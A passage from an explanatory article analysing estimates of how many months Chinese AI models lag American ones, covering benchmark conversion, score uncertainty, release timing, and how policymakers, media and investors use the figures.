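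The horizontal distance also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. Suppose the leader is at 100 and gains 2 points a month, while the follower is at 90 and gains 3. The follower has the score that the leader had five months ago, will reach the leader's present score in 3.3 months, and will draw level with the leader in ten months. Any of these three numbers could appear in print as the time China needs to catch up.

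The top LiveBench score rose from 76.2 to 83.4 in about nine months, or 0.8 points a month. At that rate, a 2.3-point gap would be a lag of roughly three months. This estimate assumes the questions stayed equally difficult. If LiveBench's team made them harder, as White and colleagues intended, the frontier was moving faster than the scores suggest and the lag was shorter.

Uncertainty in a model's score also makes its lag uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with 144.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 passed that score on 16 April, seven and a half months earlier. But the 90 percent interval for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The first American model above 147.2 was Grok 4 in July, so V3.2 would have been less than five months behind with that score, and at least ten months behind with a score of 141.0. These figures treat the American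 scores as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Real frontiers also rise in steps. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By the end of GPT-4's lead, a rival only a point or two below it would have been about a year behind. Frequent releases make the steps smaller and the conversion from points to months more stable.

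### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 range from about a month to nine months. Most are about particular models, but Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap between the countries had fallen from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. The estimates grew in November, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months in its headline, and Parekh described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

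| Source | Measure | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Zhang, in China Daily | Personal estimate | October 2026 | 2–3 |
| DeepSeek | Its own estimate for V4 Pro | April 2026 | 3–6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, unofficial score on the Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, short hacking tasks | 2026 | 4–5 |
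| UK AI Security Institute | V4 Pro, simulated network attack | 2026 | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, combined ability score | July 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, combined ability score | April 2026 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models on the Epoch index since 2023 | Data to late 2025 | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Ahmed and Parekh | Analysts' outlook | November 2026 | Up to 9 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. The UK institute's estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from five months on short tasks to more than seven on a long attack. Its figures also cover only open-weight models, so they leave out any stronger Chinese models that companies keep closed. Epoch AI's comparison includes both kinds.

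Timing accounts for another part. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one is four months behind on its release day. The lag grows to eight months before the next release cuts it back to four, so it averages six. News coverage and evaluations cluster around release days, when the lag is smallest. Epoch AI's average also covers the months between releases, which is one reason to expect it to be higher than estimates made at a launch.

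The November figures, by contrast, mainly predict the effect of new restrictions. Chinese companies could not yet have released many models built under those restrictions, so there was little to measure.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Every measured lag in the table is based on models that evaluators could access, but companies finish models before releasing them, and the delay varies. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was therefore seven and a half months behind o3's release but more than eleven months behind its announcement, assuming the announced model was about as good as the released one.

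Release delays distort the comparison only if they differ between the two countries. If American companies hold a model for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of seven months means a lag of ten months between the laboratories. Government limits like those on Mythos 5 lengthen the American delay and make the public gap look smaller. Chinese companies may also have stronger models in reserve, and public scores can't show which country has more.

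### How governments and investors use the figures

People in Washington draw opposite conclusions from a small gap. They can conclude that export controls on advanced chips have failed, a doubt that Bloomberg raised in October, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). They can also conclude that the controls need tightening before the lead disappears. Some also use the gap to argue against regulating American companies, since Kitson's report presents the limits on Anthropic as possibly helping Chinese rivals.

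Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which discloses that Alibaba owns it. Chow describes three open questions for American policy: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American technology abroad. None of these depends much on whether the lag is three weeks or three months. For instance, whether to ban Chinese open-weight models depends more on their security and on how many American companies rely on them.

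Chinese media also emphasize small gaps. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, set Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent beside Stanford's statement that the gap had "effectively closed", without explaining that the first is based on exam-style questions and the second on users' votes. The claim spread as far as the Cuban news site 14ymedio, which ran the headline *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026), meaning that China had "drastically" reduced the US advantage in AI.

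The China Daily article also contains the opposite argument. Yu warned that incompatible Chinese chips force developers to spend extra time adapting their models, and Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wanted China to catch up in high-end chips and basic research. Chinese officials can therefore cite the 3 percent figure as proof of success and the remaining weaknesses as a reason to invest more.

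Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes for investors, took the shrinking gap as a sign that Chinese companies would win market share. There is some evidence for this, since V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, over the 30 days to early October. But Lea also cautioned that rankings change and that Chinese AI companies may not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 models compete in their home market.

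In November the argument over export controls reversed. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent had announced a delay to its next model and that Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said the controls were delaying Chinese models. Tencent's announcement is more direct evidence of a slowdown than any leaderboard gap. But attributing a wider lag to the controls would require knowing how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without them. A nine-month lag would be only two months above Epoch AI's average since 2023 and five months below its maximum, so it could also be ordinary variation between releases.
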